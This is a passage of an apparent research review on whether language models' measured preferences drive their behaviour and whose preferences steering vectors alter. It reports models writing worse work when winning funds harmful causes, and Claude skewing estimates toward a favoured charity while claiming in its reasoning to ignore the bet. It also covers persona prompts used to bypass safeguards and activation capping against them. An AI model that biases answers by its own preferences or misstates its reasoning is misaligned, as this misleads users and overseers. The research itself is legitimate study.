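The appeal, an instruction to use the maximum care and effort available, clearly improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the highly ranked outcomes did so in none. The win rates exclude ties, which the judges declared in more than half of the comparisons between high-ranked and low-ranked outcomes. Counting each tie as half a win would lower the 51.2% win rate to about 50.6%, so excluding ties doesn't hide an effect.

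The differences in utility don't seem to have been too small to matter. They averaged 2.18, enough for the higher-utility option to win more than 90% of direct choices if both utilities have a standard deviation of 1. Larger differences also didn't reliably lead to more wins. Letting the models reason before writing their essays didn't change the result either.

Appeals for effort improved the model's work, but good outcomes didn't. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 people didn't produce better work than a competition with no stated outcome. In a separate comparison, highly ranked outcomes won only 48.6% of the time against the plain prompt that the appeals for effort had beaten easily. These results count against the explanation that high-ranked and low-ranked outcomes tied because the model did its best for both. Effort has no obvious downside for a language model, so one that cared even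 slightly about saving a single jellyfish would have no reason to hold back. But that model should also do better work for a good outcome than for none, and an appeal for effort should add nothing.

The appeals for maximum effort show that the judges could detect better work, but they are weaker evidence about motivation, because such an appeal is an instruction and models are trained to follow instructions. The appeals also made the postmortems about 66 words longer, and the judges tended to favour longer ones. Length doesn't explain all of the improvement, though, since another model also found deeper arguments in the essays and more concrete recommendations in the postmortems. Still, the experiment doesn't show that an attractive prize would have produced better work, even if the model truly wanted it.

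### Bad outcomes do change the work

In the harmful condition, winning would fund work such as research on biological weapons that target particular ethnic groups. Models sometimes refused, but even after Zhou and Ackerman removed those answers, the remaining work won only 40.5% of comparisons with work written for no stated outcome. Grant abstracts won 29.9%.

This result complicates the conclusion that outcomes don't motivate models, because a model that wanted to prevent harm would have reason to write badly when winning would cause it. But the result might instead be a weaker form of refusal. A model that has learned to avoid text about weapons could write a shorter, vaguer abstract without trying to lose. Zhou and Ackerman chose the harmful outcomes because developers had probably trained models against them, and they didn't measure how each model ranked those outcomes.

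The outcomes that the models did rank show a hint of the same effect. In the 10% of comparisons with the largest differences in utility, the highly ranked outcome won 57.3% of the time. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, Ackerman's post about the experiment, reports that this came entirely from the political policies and attributes it to worse work for disliked policies rather than better work for favoured ones. The lowest-ranked policies included a total ban on abortion and wider use of the death penalty. Even the lowest-ranked outcomes in the other groups saved a life, so most of the experiment compared good outcomes with better ones.

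The experiment is therefore strong evidence that attractive outcomes don't improve a model's work, but weaker evidence that outcomes don't matter to it. Similarly, steering produced avoidance more easily than attraction in Gemma's choices between harmless tasks and in OLMo's control of its own steering.

### What the experiment leaves open

A commenter on Ackerman's post suggested that the models could probably tell the competition was fake. Ackerman replied that the harmful outcomes appeared in the same kind of prompt and did affect the work, and that the models rarely expressed suspicion in their written reasoning. This reply is only partly convincing, because a model can react badly to a description of a bioweapons programme without believing the programme exists. Many models, for example, refuse harmful requests even in openly fictional settings. So the experiment shows that models process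 the promised outcome, but not that they expect it to happen.

Another possibility is that training has taught models to do good work whatever the reward. The models weren't already doing their best on these tasks, because appeals for effort improved their writing. (Ackerman used writing because even a strong appeal brought no improvement on standard tests of science, mathematics and coding.) But training might also have made a model's effort depend only on what the user asks for, and the experiment can't exclude this. In that case, the model may still have preferences that training keeps out of its work, but they wouldn't motivate it here.

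The experiment also gives little evidence about preferences for tasks, because the two prompts in each comparison always set the same task. A model could be indifferent to pandas and still prefer writing a story to filling in a table. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports that language models have strong and stable preferences about how to spend their time, including an aversion to tedious work. Training a model to be a helpful assistant should discourage such an aversion, so developers probably did not intend it.

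There is some evidence that measured preferences correlate with effort. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), models reported how motivated they were to do various tasks and then did them. Another model rated the results, and tasks with higher reported motivation got higher ratings for quality and effort. Replying to a comment about this paper, Ackerman said that a model's report of how much it likes a task may really be a prediction of how well it will do. Someone who says they love crosswords is often just good at them. The correlation can't show whether motivation or expected performance explains the ratings, because the tasks differ along with the reported motivation.

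Gilg and colleagues derived their steering vector from Gemma's choices of tasks that it then carried out. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test preferences of this kind, so their result applies less directly to steering. It applies more directly to Mazeika and colleagues' claim that models have value systems, because both studies used the same kind of outcomes and measured preferences in the same way.

### Advice, refusals and test scores

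In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute looked at a wider range of behaviour. They tested five leading models from two unnamed companies. Each model saw every pair of 72 possible donation recipients and chose one from each pair. It also ranked half of the recipients in a single answer, and this ranking agreed closely with the one from its paired choices (correlations of 0.91 to 0.92). The researchers then tested whether the preferences predicted what the models did in separate conversations.

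| Behaviour | Result |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two recipients to donate to | Correlation with preference of 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Dividing $100,000 between recipients for a user | Correlation of 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing to give donation advice | More refusals for less-preferred recipients in all five models (0.57 to 0.83) |
| Answering reading questions to earn a donation | Better for preferred recipients in two models, worse in one, no clear effect in two |
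| Multi-step tasks with tools to earn a donation | No significant effect in any model |

Measured preferences correlate very strongly with donation advice, but asking which charity deserves a donation is close to asking which one the model prefers. A model that has only learned to call one charity better than another will give the same answer to both questions. The agreement shows that the ranking is stable across conversations and wordings, but it doesn't show that the model is trying to get money to the charities it prefers.

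The refusals are more informative because nobody asked the models to express a preference by refusing. However, a controversial organisation could both rank low and make a model cautious, without the low rank causing the caution. The models' explanations also differed by recipient. Three models said that donating was a personal decision in 96 to 99% of refusals involving the most-preferred recipients, compared with 51 to 61% for the least-preferred.

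The reading questions most closely resemble Zhou and Ackerman's experiment. The user would donate any competition winnings to a named recipient, so the model could help the recipient by answering correctly. In the model with the strongest correlation, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least-preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most-preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. A person who cared which charity got the money might not do any better, since it is hard to improve reading comprehension through motivation alone.

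The null result for tasks with tools is weak evidence of no effect. Slama and colleagues tested only the five most-preferred and five least-preferred recipients for each model, and they say they could have missed a small effect.

They offer two explanations for the overall pattern. Training for helpfulness may outweigh the models' preferences when a user needs a task done, or the preferences may be learned associations that produce consistent rankings without much influence on behaviour. They think their results probably reflect associations. But they kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, which would make any deliberate pursuit of an outcome less likely to appear.

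### When the outcome does affect behaviour

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026). In one experiment, the researchers gave models a Bitcoin wallet and told them to send a small sum to a named recipient. The tool for sending money always returned an error, and the researchers counted how many times a model tried before giving up. They also asked the models to rate, from 0 to 100, how much they would like a donation to go to each recipient.

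The models made more attempts for recipients they rated higher. The correlation between rating and number of attempts was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude and Gemini were most persistent when they could choose the recipient.

Betley and colleagues also kept the task almost the same and changed who would benefit, but they got a positive result where Zhou and Ackerman did not. Their models were more capable, which may partly explain the difference. They also measured whether the model tried again, which is an easy way to put in more effort, whereas writing a better essay requires the model to find improvements. And their instruction included the recipient, so the model could hardly treat the recipient as irrelevant to the task.

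The result could also come from reluctance to help some recipients rather than enthusiasm for helping others. Betley and colleagues removed outright refusals, but a model that is uneasy about a recipient may treat the first error as a reason to stop. That would produce a correlation even if no model tried unusually hard for anyone. The researchers describe the experiment as exploratory, and it doesn't show which explanation is correct.

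In another experiment, the user asked for an estimate, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentioned a bet. If the estimate was above a threshold, money would go to a good cause, and if it was below, to a bad one. In other prompts the two were reversed. Betley and colleagues set the threshold at the model's median estimate without the bet, so an unaffected model would land on the good side half the time. They measured bias as

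bias = 2 × (share of estimates on the good side − 0.5)

The bias was about 0.8 for Claude Opus 4.8, meaning about 90% of its estimates favoured the good cause. For GPT-5.6, the bias was 0.16, with 58% of estimates favouring the good cause. Claude often revised its estimate until it favoured the good cause, while stating in its reasoning that it was ignoring the bet.

So an outcome can influence an answer even when the user has asked for something else. Unlike in the writing competition, the model only has to pick a number, and that number decides who gets the money. In effect, the model is choosing between outcomes again, although the prompt doesn't present the task as a choice.

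The same is true when models choose between leisure activities for a group of friends who have asked for a random pick. How often GPT-5.5 picked an activity correlated at 0.82 with how much it had said it liked it. The correlation fell to 0.14 when the model could use a tool that tossed a coin. (Some of the effect may come from the model's view of what would be good for the friends, since its ratings for the two were similar.)

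Measured preferences therefore seem to affect behaviour most when the answer itself selects an outcome, as in advice, estimates and supposedly random picks. Apart from the Bitcoin experiment, there is much less evidence that they make a model work harder or better to bring an outcome about. A vector that changes these preferences could matter a lot to a user who relies on the model's advice, even if it doesn't give the model a goal to pursue through other tasks.

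### From answers to games

A model might also have preferences that fail to carry over because it plans badly. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) tried to distinguish bad planning from a lack of preferences. They gave three open models 15 sets of choices, most of them about dividing money or paying for environmental benefits. Ten sets were established tests, and the researchers designed the other five. The models also played three games with a scripted partner, which involved contributing to a shared fund, preventing a collective loss and using a limited resource.

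Every choice led to an amount of money X for the model, an amount Y for its partner and an environmental benefit E. Abels and colleagues could therefore describe preferences in the questions and in the games with one formula, which is, apart from a constant:

U = m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + eE

Here m is the weight on money, a is the share of that weight placed on the partner's money, q is the dislike of inequality, and e is the weight on the environment.

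Suppose each token a player puts into the shared fund returns 0.5 tokens to that player and 0.8 to the partner. Contributing a token then costs the player 0.5 and gains the partner 0.8. In a single round where only money matters, contributing is worthwhile when 0.8a > 0.5(1 − a), which means a is above about 0.38. A model whose answers to the questions implied an a of 0.5 should contribute, and one with an a of 0.2 should keep its tokens.

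A model might keep its tokens for other reasons, though, so Abels and colleagues also estimated how far ahead it planned, how much it discounted later rounds, how closely it followed its own preferences, how often it repeated its last move and how often it chose at random. The prompt explained the rule the partner followed, so the model had less need to guess how the partner would act.

Even so, the preferences inferred from the questions didn't consistently predict how the models played. A description fitted to one game predicted play in the others with some success. This suggests that the games have something in common that the questions don't measure. It may be a more stable set of priorities when goals conflict, but it may also include habits of play, since the fitted description covers those too.

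This makes Sun and Zhang's steering result more interesting, because their altruism vector came from written answers to moral dilemmas and still changed what a model did in games. But a vector fitted to answers about dividing money may not represent what guides the model when it plays.

### Could models be copying people's choices?

A model could learn a consistent ranking from text about what people prefer without acquiring anything that motivates it. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested how readily GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B copy reported choices. They described two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and told the models that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a sure amount in one currency and a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal probability. The models took the sure amount more often when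 it was in the currency that people were said to prefer.

In the next experiment, the models instead read that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. This doesn't show which currency people like, because anyone would take the larger amount. The models still favoured Tenits about as strongly as before.

The copied preference weakened when following it meant accepting less value. The models followed the popular currency in 37.5% of runs when the sure amount was worth as much as the lottery, but in only 17.0% when it was worth half as much. A ranking could therefore look firm in forced choices where nothing else is at stake, yet have little influence when something else is.

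Yechiam and Tarabeih also had the models read abstracts of research on loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. GPT-4o gave losses 1.79 times the weight of gains after reading an abstract that reported strong loss aversion, and 1.04 times after reading one that reported almost none. The model had been told to answer using only the information provided, which makes this difference less surprising.

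All of these experiments put the reports of human behaviour in the prompt, so they show that a model can turn such reports into choices of its own, but not that its preferences from training arose this way. Some of those preferences don't look like simple copies of human choices. Zhou and Ackerman's models valued saving people from sub-Saharan Africa well above saving people from Western Europe. Most people would be unlikely to choose this way, although the preference could reflect what charities write about. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had models choose hotel rooms for a user. The choices implied a willingness to pay for extras that was generally higher than in a study of human guests. It fell when the prompt included examples of cheap bookings and rose when the examples were expensive.

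## Whose preference is being steered?

When Gilg and colleagues first steered Gemma's choices, Gemma was acting as its default Assistant. The same network can also play a mathematician or a sadist, and these characters choose very different tasks. So if steering changes a preference, that preference might belong to the network, the Assistant, or whichever character is active.

If the network has the preference, it should show up whichever character is speaking, and a researcher who measured it in the Assistant could expect to find it in every other character. If only the Assistant has it, it should disappear when a user persuades the model to play someone else. A third possibility is that the steered variable represents what the current character likes. It would then represent the Assistant's preference only while the Assistant is speaking, and the same steering could strengthen very different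 preferences when the model plays another character.

### Does the Assistant's preference vector work for other characters?

Gilg and colleagues chose six other characters with different tastes and described them to Gemma. The mathematician has no patience for creative writing, and the slacker wants whatever takes the least effort. The evil character, Damien Kross, enjoys cruelty for its own sake. The others are a strategist, a contrarian and Aura, an AI that believes it has subjective experience. The researchers gave Gemma one of these descriptions before each choice and fitted separate utilities for each character on the same 6,000 tasks.

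The researchers trained the probe only on the Assistant, but when they applied it to Gemma's activations as the evil character, its predictions correlated with that character's utilities at +0.243. The evil character's utilities correlate with the Assistant's at −0.146, so their tastes are slightly opposed. If the preference vector represented only what the Assistant likes, its scores should also have correlated negatively with the evil character's utilities.

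A correlation of 0.243 is weak and accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the utilities. It matters because it is positive, whereas the Assistant's own preferences would have given a negative correlation. The pattern also held when the researchers trained a probe on each of the seven characters and tested it on the other six. In all 42 combinations, the probe predicted the new character's utilities better than the training character's utilities did. So the characters seem to share some of the representations behind their preferences.

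A probe trained on one character transfers only partly to another. In the 30 combinations that leave out the Assistant, the probe's predictions had an average correlation of 0.43 with the utilities of the character Gemma was playing, but 0.67 with those of the character the probe was trained on. A probe trained on the slacker therefore tends to predict the slacker's preferences even when Gemma plays the strategist. Training on four characters instead of one, with the same total number of tasks, raised the average correlation for a new character from 0.49 to 0.71.

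### How the score changes sign under the evil character

The evil character gives a more direct test of what the vector represents. Gilg and colleagues took 500 harmful requests and had a language model rewrite each one as a harmless request on the same topic. They gave Gemma each request with a reply that carried it out, as though Gemma had written the reply, and applied the probe at the end of the reply. They then compared the two scores in each pair:

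difference = score for the harmful task − score for the harmless task

The difference is the harmful task's score minus the harmless task's, so a negative difference means the harmless task scored higher. For example, if the harmful task scores 1 and the harmless one scores 5, the difference is −4. The table gives the average differences for the preference vector and for the probe on the text encoder's output.

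| Character | Preference vector | Text encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | −4.52 | −3.23 |
| Evil | +1.15 | −1.01 |

The tasks and replies are the same in both rows, and only the description of the character changes. If the vector detected harmless content or represented what the Assistant likes, the difference should have stayed negative under the evil character. Instead it was positive, as we would expect if the vector represents what the current character likes. The text encoder's difference stayed negative on the same conversations, including the description of the evil character, so the wording alone doesn't easily explain the change.

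The sign flipped only on Gemma, and only at the end of the reply. On Gemma at the end of the user's message, and on Qwen-3.5-122B at both points, the difference moved towards zero but stayed negative. Aura's description also reduced the difference without changing its sign, so a smaller difference isn't specific to evil characters.

A small experiment in Beckmann and Butlin's *Where is the Mind?* (2026) may explain why the position matters. They had Qwen 3 32B process a conversation in which it gradually became an Aura-like character, and steered it to stay close to the Assistant only while it was writing. This had almost no effect on the relevant activations while the model was reading the user's messages. They suggest that while reading, the model represents the user instead of its own character. If Gemma works similarly, the evil character's preferences would be clearer at the end of its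 own reply. But this can't be the whole explanation, because telling Gemma that it was a compulsive liar reversed the vector's scores for true and false statements even at the end of the user's message.

The results for truth are also harder to interpret, because an instruction to lie reversed the text encoder's scores too. The pattern was different for political statements. On Qwen, the difference changed sign depending on whether the prompt described a Democrat or a Republican, while on Gemma it was large for the Democrat and near zero for the Republican.

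### One vector steers every character

Gilg and colleagues also used the Assistant's vector to steer Gemma's choices as each of the six prompted characters, again adding it to one task and subtracting it from the other. On average, Gemma chose a task about 5% of the time when they subtracted the vector from it and about 95% of the time when they added it. The smallest change for any character was 81 percentage points. Steering only one task had about half the effect.

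Adding the vector to one of two harmless tasks hardly made the Assistant more likely to choose it, but raised the evil character's chance of choosing it above 70%. This supports the explanation that the Assistant had little room to like harmless tasks more, whereas the evil character dislikes them.

In open conversation, the same steering affected characters differently. A judge model rated how evil the answers were without knowing which ones came from steering. Steering raised the evil character's average from 3.14 to 4.9, while the Assistant stayed at about 1, the bottom of the scale. When asked what makes a meaningful life, the unsteered model refused to play the evil character and recommended empathy and learning, while the steered model praised betrayal and a well-timed misfortune. The vector can therefore strengthen an evil character that the prompt has already described, but it doesn't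 represent evil itself.

### Preference or obedience to the prompt?

In this last result, Gemma went from refusing the role to playing it fully, so another possible explanation is that the vector simply makes the model obey its character's description. That would also explain why harmful replies score higher under the evil character, since they fit its description.

Gilg and colleagues reply that steering can make a character act against its description. When they added the vector to a helpful task and subtracted it from a harmful one, the evil character chose the helpful task. If the vector increased obedience in general, steering either task should have pushed the evil character towards the harmful one.

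The reply answers the objection that the vector makes the model more obedient in general, but not a more specific version of it. The vector might mark a task as something the current character is supposed to choose. Adding it to a helpful task would then make that task seem to suit the evil character, and the model could choose it out of obedience. With the character's description moved to an earlier message, steering still moved the evil character's choices between about 10% and 90%, compared with 6% and 94% before. This doesn't rule out obedience, because the description was still part of the conversation.

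Two of the earlier results are harder to explain as obedience. Strong steering in either direction made the Assistant turn down requests, although it had no character description to obey. The vector also tracked Gemma's choices when a prompt gave the model conflicting reasons. The researchers add that the probe's training included no character prompts, but they accept that this is a plausibility argument, not evidence, and that their results don't rule out every explanation based on following instructions.

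So obedience seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, but there may be no sharp line between a character's preferences and the choices prescribed in its description. When a prompt creates a character in one paragraph, the model has little other information about what that character prefers.

### Characters trained into the weights

One way to separate them is to train a character into the model, so that no description is needed. Gilg and colleagues used eleven versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to be, for example, sarcastic, loving or covertly malicious. A probe trained on the ordinary model predicted the preferences of all eleven better than the ordinary model's own preferences did. For the malicious character, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.25 with the character's preferences, compared with −0.14 for the ordinary model's preferences.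 The probe results use the best layer for each character, which makes the probe look somewhat better than it would at a layer fixed in advance.

The same approach failed on Qwen-3.5-122B. The researchers trained it on 1,485 examples to behave as a sadist, and it then chose the harmful task in 78% of pairs. Each probe worked well on its own character (0.94 for the ordinary Assistant and 0.71 for the sadist), but the Assistant's probe correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and the sadist's probe at +0.05 with the Assistant's.

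A figure near zero could still be better than the Assistant's own preferences would give, because the sadist ranked topics in roughly the opposite order. But it is far below the 0.4 to 0.7 typical for prompted characters on Gemma. Training may have given the sadist its own way of representing what it likes. A larger model may also have room to keep characters' preferences separate, while a smaller one has to reuse the same representations. We can't tell which from this comparison, because it changes both the model and the way of creating the character. For now, the claim that characters share a preference vector is well supported for prompted characters on Gemma and uncertain elsewhere.

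### Directions that change during a conversation

Models represent traits, as well as evaluations, differently in different roles. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (2026) reports that the vector for a trait such as assertiveness depends on which character the model is playing when researchers compute it. These differences correspond to differences in how steering changes behaviour and how well probes work. A vector computed while the model plays the Assistant may therefore work less well on other characters, which fits the imperfect transfer between Gemma's characters.

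A role can also change partway through a conversation without an instruction to play someone new. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in Gemma-3-27B in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They gave the model yes-or-no questions with both possible answers and found a direction that separated true answers from false ones. To make sure the direction didn't just track which answer Gemma was expected to give, they included examples in which the user had announced it was "opposite day" and asked for wrong answers.

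They then ran Gemma through a prewritten conversation in which the AI talks about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. By the end, false answers about chakras scored as more factual on the direction than true ones. Gemma's accuracy on these questions fell from 78% to zero, while its accuracy on basic science only fell from 99% to 95%. In another conversation, two AIs argued about whether they were conscious, and the direction's scores switched depending on which side Gemma was playing.

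Science fiction stories had a much weaker effect, even when they were about a conscious AI named Gemma. So it seems to matter whether the model has been speaking as the character, not just whether the topic has come up. Lampinen and colleagues think Gemma's representations change to fit its role while its underlying beliefs stay the same. But they tested only a few conversations and didn't establish that this direction causes Gemma's answers.

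In separate steering experiments, the same intervention had opposite effects at different points in some conversations. If this also happens with preferences, a vector that makes the Assistant favour railway tasks at the start of a conversation could make the model avoid them once it has become a different character. The vector would still have an effect, but it would no longer be accurate to describe that effect as making the model like railways.

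### How firmly is the Assistant in place?

We could attribute a preference to the Assistant with little trouble if models nearly always stayed in that persona. *The Assistant Axis* investigates how easily they leave it. The researchers had three models play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost. They then subtracted the average activation for those roles from the average for the default Assistant, and called the resulting vector the Assistant Axis.

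Steering away from the Assistant made the models more likely to take on another identity fully. Qwen 3 32B, told to act as a debugger and then asked its name, normally answered that it was Qwen. With steering, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with more than a decade of experience. When a model trained only to predict text was steered towards the Assistant, it described itself as someone like a therapist or a consultant. The Assistant therefore seems to be built partly from helpful human characters the model had already learned.

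Ordinary conversation can also move a model along the axis. In simulated conversations, models stayed close to the Assistant when they helped with code or writing, but moved away from it when users discussed emotional problems or asked about the AI's own nature. The content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. *The Assistant Axis* concludes that training only loosely ties models to the Assistant.

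The researchers could hold a model in place with a one-sided version of clamping, which they call activation capping. If v has length 1 and h·v is the amount of the axis in the activation h,

h′ = h + max(τ − h·v, 0)v

where τ is the lowest amount allowed. With τ = 3, an activation that contains 1 unit of the axis gains 2, and one that contains 4 stays the same. Capping several layers reduced harmful answers to prompts that use a character to get round a model's safeguards by nearly 60%, without lowering scores on tests of ability. So an intervention can change what a model is willing to do by changing which character is active, even if no character's preferences change. A steering experiment that reports a new preference needs to exclude this possibility.

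### The Assistant as a character

In *The Persona Selection Model*, a post from Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) attribute the preferences to the Assistant. They compare a language model to an author. The model learns to simulate many characters in its first phase of training, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant. Just as we can say that Hamlet wants revenge without saying that Shakespeare did, they think we can describe the Assistant's goals without attributing them to the network. On this view, steering a preference is like rewriting a character's motives.

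Marks and colleagues are unsure whether every goal belongs to a character. The network might have alien goals of its own and use the Assistant as a mask, an idea that AI researchers often illustrate with a monster called a shoggoth. At the opposite extreme, the network might be like an operating system that runs the characters but has no goals of its own. In an intermediate case, a model might learn to switch characters whenever a user seems bored. The system as a whole would then pursue the user's attention, even though none of its characters cared about it.

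Gilg and colleagues looked for signs of one agent behind all of Gemma's characters. If there were one, probes trained on different characters should all be biased towards its preferences. Each probe's predictions were biased towards the character it was trained on. Beyond that, the predictions were biased towards several characters about equally, with the mathematician slightly ahead of the Assistant. This is evidence against an Assistant hidden beneath the other characters. It is less informative about an alien agent, because the researchers could compare the predictions only with the preferences of characters they had measured.

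A coin-flip experiment suggests that some preferences extend beyond the Assistant's own speech. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin to decide Claude's next task. Heads meant a question about dice, and tails meant working out how to poison a city's water supply. Claude completed the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of the message, it gave a much higher probability to the outcome that led to its preferred task, while the model it was built from usually gave each outcome about 50%.

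If the Assistant alone had preferences, they shouldn't affect a prediction about someone else's coin. Perhaps the network itself has come to share the Assistant's preferences, or perhaps the Assistant's traits affect everything the network writes. A simpler explanation for the water supply example is that training has made Claude avoid any text that leads towards a harmful task.

### The conversation or the character?

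Philosophers have proposed other candidates. Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that we talk to "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, each tied to the thread of memory in a single conversation. Beckmann and Butlin report that he rejects the model itself as a candidate because it is an abstract object, doesn't change during a conversation and behaves very differently across contexts. Hardware is a poor candidate too, since one conversation may run on several servers and one chip may handle many conversations.

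Beckmann and Butlin think replacing the model partway through a conversation should count as replacing the mind. Their example is a line of verse that Claude planned to end with "rabbit". The plan existed in activations that later steps could use. A different model that took over halfway through the line would receive only the words written so far, and might produce a different ending. They therefore prefer the "virtual instance", one model running in one conversation, to Chalmers's thread.

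They also defend two views on which the character matters. On the instance-persona view, a mind is the part of a conversation in which one character is active, so a conversation that turns the Assistant into Aura contains two minds, one after the other. On the model-persona view, a mind consists of the mechanisms in a model that produce a character, wherever that character appears. On this second view, a user who lost an account and later brought Aura back in a new conversation would have found the same Aura.

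| View | What has the preference | If the Assistant becomes Aura |
|---|---|---|
| Thread | The conversation, even if the model changes | The same bearer has new preferences |
| Virtual instance | One model in one conversation | The same bearer has new preferences |
| Instance-persona | One character's part of a conversation | A new bearer replaces the old one |
| Model-persona | The mechanisms behind a character, across conversations | A different bearer becomes active |
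| Persona selection model | The character, such as the Assistant | A different character has the preferences |

The main advantage of the persona views is that a character's choices make sense together, whereas a single conversation may contain a helpful Assistant and then a character that hates helping. But the new character can still use what the old one learned and planned, which makes the two look more like one individual whose personality has changed. The model-persona view has the opposite problem, because it treats Aura as one individual across conversations that share no memories and may leave it with contradictory beliefs. It also requires characters to be distinct and recognisable, and the evidence for this is still limited.

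Beckmann and Butlin also tested how a character persists within a conversation. They took an Aura conversation with Qwen 3 32B and steered the stored activations for the model's past replies towards the Assistant, without changing any words. When asked who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times before the change and a language model all ten times after it. Which character answers therefore depends partly on the stored activations from earlier replies.

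The experiments on Gemma can't distinguish between most of these views. Gemma played one character throughout each short conversation when choosing between tasks, so the thread, the virtual instance and the character's part of the conversation were all the same thing. The results count against the network having one fixed ranking of tasks, since its choices and the vector's scores both changed with the character. The network seems to represent what different characters like in a partly shared way, while the character determines which tasks are favoured. The steered variable can therefore reasonably be called the Assistant's preference when the Assistant is active, but we shouldn't assume that the same preference will remain when Gemma plays another character.

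## Which experiments would tell the readings apart?

Running seven tests on a single vector, such as one that makes a model talk about railways, could settle much of this dispute. Gilg and colleagues have already tried one of them, removing the direction, on their preference vector. Other researchers have tested unsteered models for effort and for how they pursue a goal when circumstances change, but the steering versions of those two tests are still proposals. The other four tests are also proposals: separating mention from promotion, making an outcome worthless, making the model give up more to get it, and using steering as a reward.

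### Mention against promotion

In most steering experiments, the option that mentions the steered concept also helps it. If steering makes a model pick "Reopen the railway line" more often, the model may have come to favour railways, or the word "railway" may just have become more attractive. To separate the two, researchers could have the model advise a government on four kinds of policy, each paired with a neutral one such as repainting public buildings:

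| | Helps railways | Harms railways |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions them | Reopen a disused railway line | Turn a railway line into a car park |
| Silent about them | Raise the tax on lorry freight | Abolish the tax on lorry freight |

The model answers with a letter while the researchers steer it at a moderate strength. Suppose for simplicity that it picks each policy half the time without steering. These constructed figures show how often it would pick each one with steering:

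| Policy | Association | Preference | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention, help | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Mention, harm | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Silent, help | 50% | 80% | 67% |
| Silent, harm | 50% | 20% | 33% |

The first row is the same in all three columns, so an experiment that used only that kind of policy couldn't tell the readings apart. If the style reading is right, every figure would stay at 50% and only the model's comments would change.

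A logistic regression reduces the four rates to two numbers. It works with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of picking a policy divided by the chance of not picking it. A rate of 80% has log-odds of ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, while 50% has 0 and 20% has −1.39. The formula is

log-odds = m × M + p × H

where M is 1 if the policy mentions railways and 0 if it doesn't, and H is 1 if it helps them and −1 if it harms them. The fitted m measures the pull of the mention and p the pull of the promotion. Association gives m = 1.39 and p = 0, and preference gives m = 0 and p = 1.39. In the mixed case both are 0.69, so the log-odds are 1.39, 0, 0.69 and −0.69. A vector can therefore do both things at once, and the regression estimates how much of each.

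The formula wouldn't fit some results, such as rates of 80, 20, 50 and 50%. The model would then favour railways only in policies that mention them, and the regression would need a third term for the combination of mention and promotion. In that case, steering might have made good news about railways more likely in the text without giving the model a preference about what happens to them.

Real models won't start at 50%. An assistant may already dislike turning a railway into a car park, so researchers should fit m and p with and without steering and look at how each changes.

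The silent policies are the weak point of the design, because a model that favoured railways might not realise that a tax on lorries moves freight onto trains, so its choices would look like association. Researchers should ask the model in a separate conversation which policies help railways, drop the ones it gets wrong, and repeat the check under steering. The harmful policies pose another problem, because closing a railway also sounds bad for passengers. A vector for general pleasantness would make the model avoid such policies, and this could be mistaken for a preference for railways. Adding policies that help or harm libraries would separate the two explanations, since a preference for railways shouldn't affect choices about libraries.

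### Making an outcome worthless after steering

Adams and Dickinson's rats pressed a lever less after they developed an aversion to the food it had delivered. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) proposes a version of this experiment for AI agents, to find out whether one could model compulsive behaviour. The agent would earn rewards for its responses until the researchers made the outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent that it was now worthless. The final test would give no feedback, so the agent couldn't learn from it.

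A steering version could take place within one conversation:

1. The model uses two tools with neutral names. K returns railway photographs and M returns recipes. The researchers steer with the railway vector while the model processes the photographs, and it comes to use K more often.
2. They switch the steering off, and the model reads that the photographs are forgeries. In control conversations, it reads that the recipes are unsafe.
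3. The model chooses between the tools again but receives no results.
4. The researchers ask it which tool returned what.

A helpful assistant will avoid forgeries even without steering, so the researchers should measure how much steering increases the use of K. Suppose an unsteered model uses K 50% of the time before the news that the photographs are forged and 20% afterwards, while the steered model starts at 80%. If steering made the model value the photographs, the forgeries should be worthless to it, and its use of K should also fall to about 20%. If steering only linked K to an attractive topic, its effect should remain after the news. The news would lower the log-odds of using K by 1.39 and steering would still raise them by 1.39, so the model would use K about half the time. On the style reading, steering wouldn't have increased the use of K in the first place.

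The researchers switch the steering off so that it can't cancel out the bad news. Berg and Kaiser's experiment suggests that the effect of earlier steering can persist in the model's stored activations. The test is also worth running with the steering on. If the model's use of K fell only when the steering was off, the vector itself had probably been supplying the value.

The last step is needed because a model that could no longer match its tools to their outcomes would also keep using K, whatever its preferences about the photographs. Schulz and Scheuber describe a similar problem in an experiment on patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. The patients kept responding for worthless outcomes more often than healthy people did, but they also knew less about which response earned which outcome.

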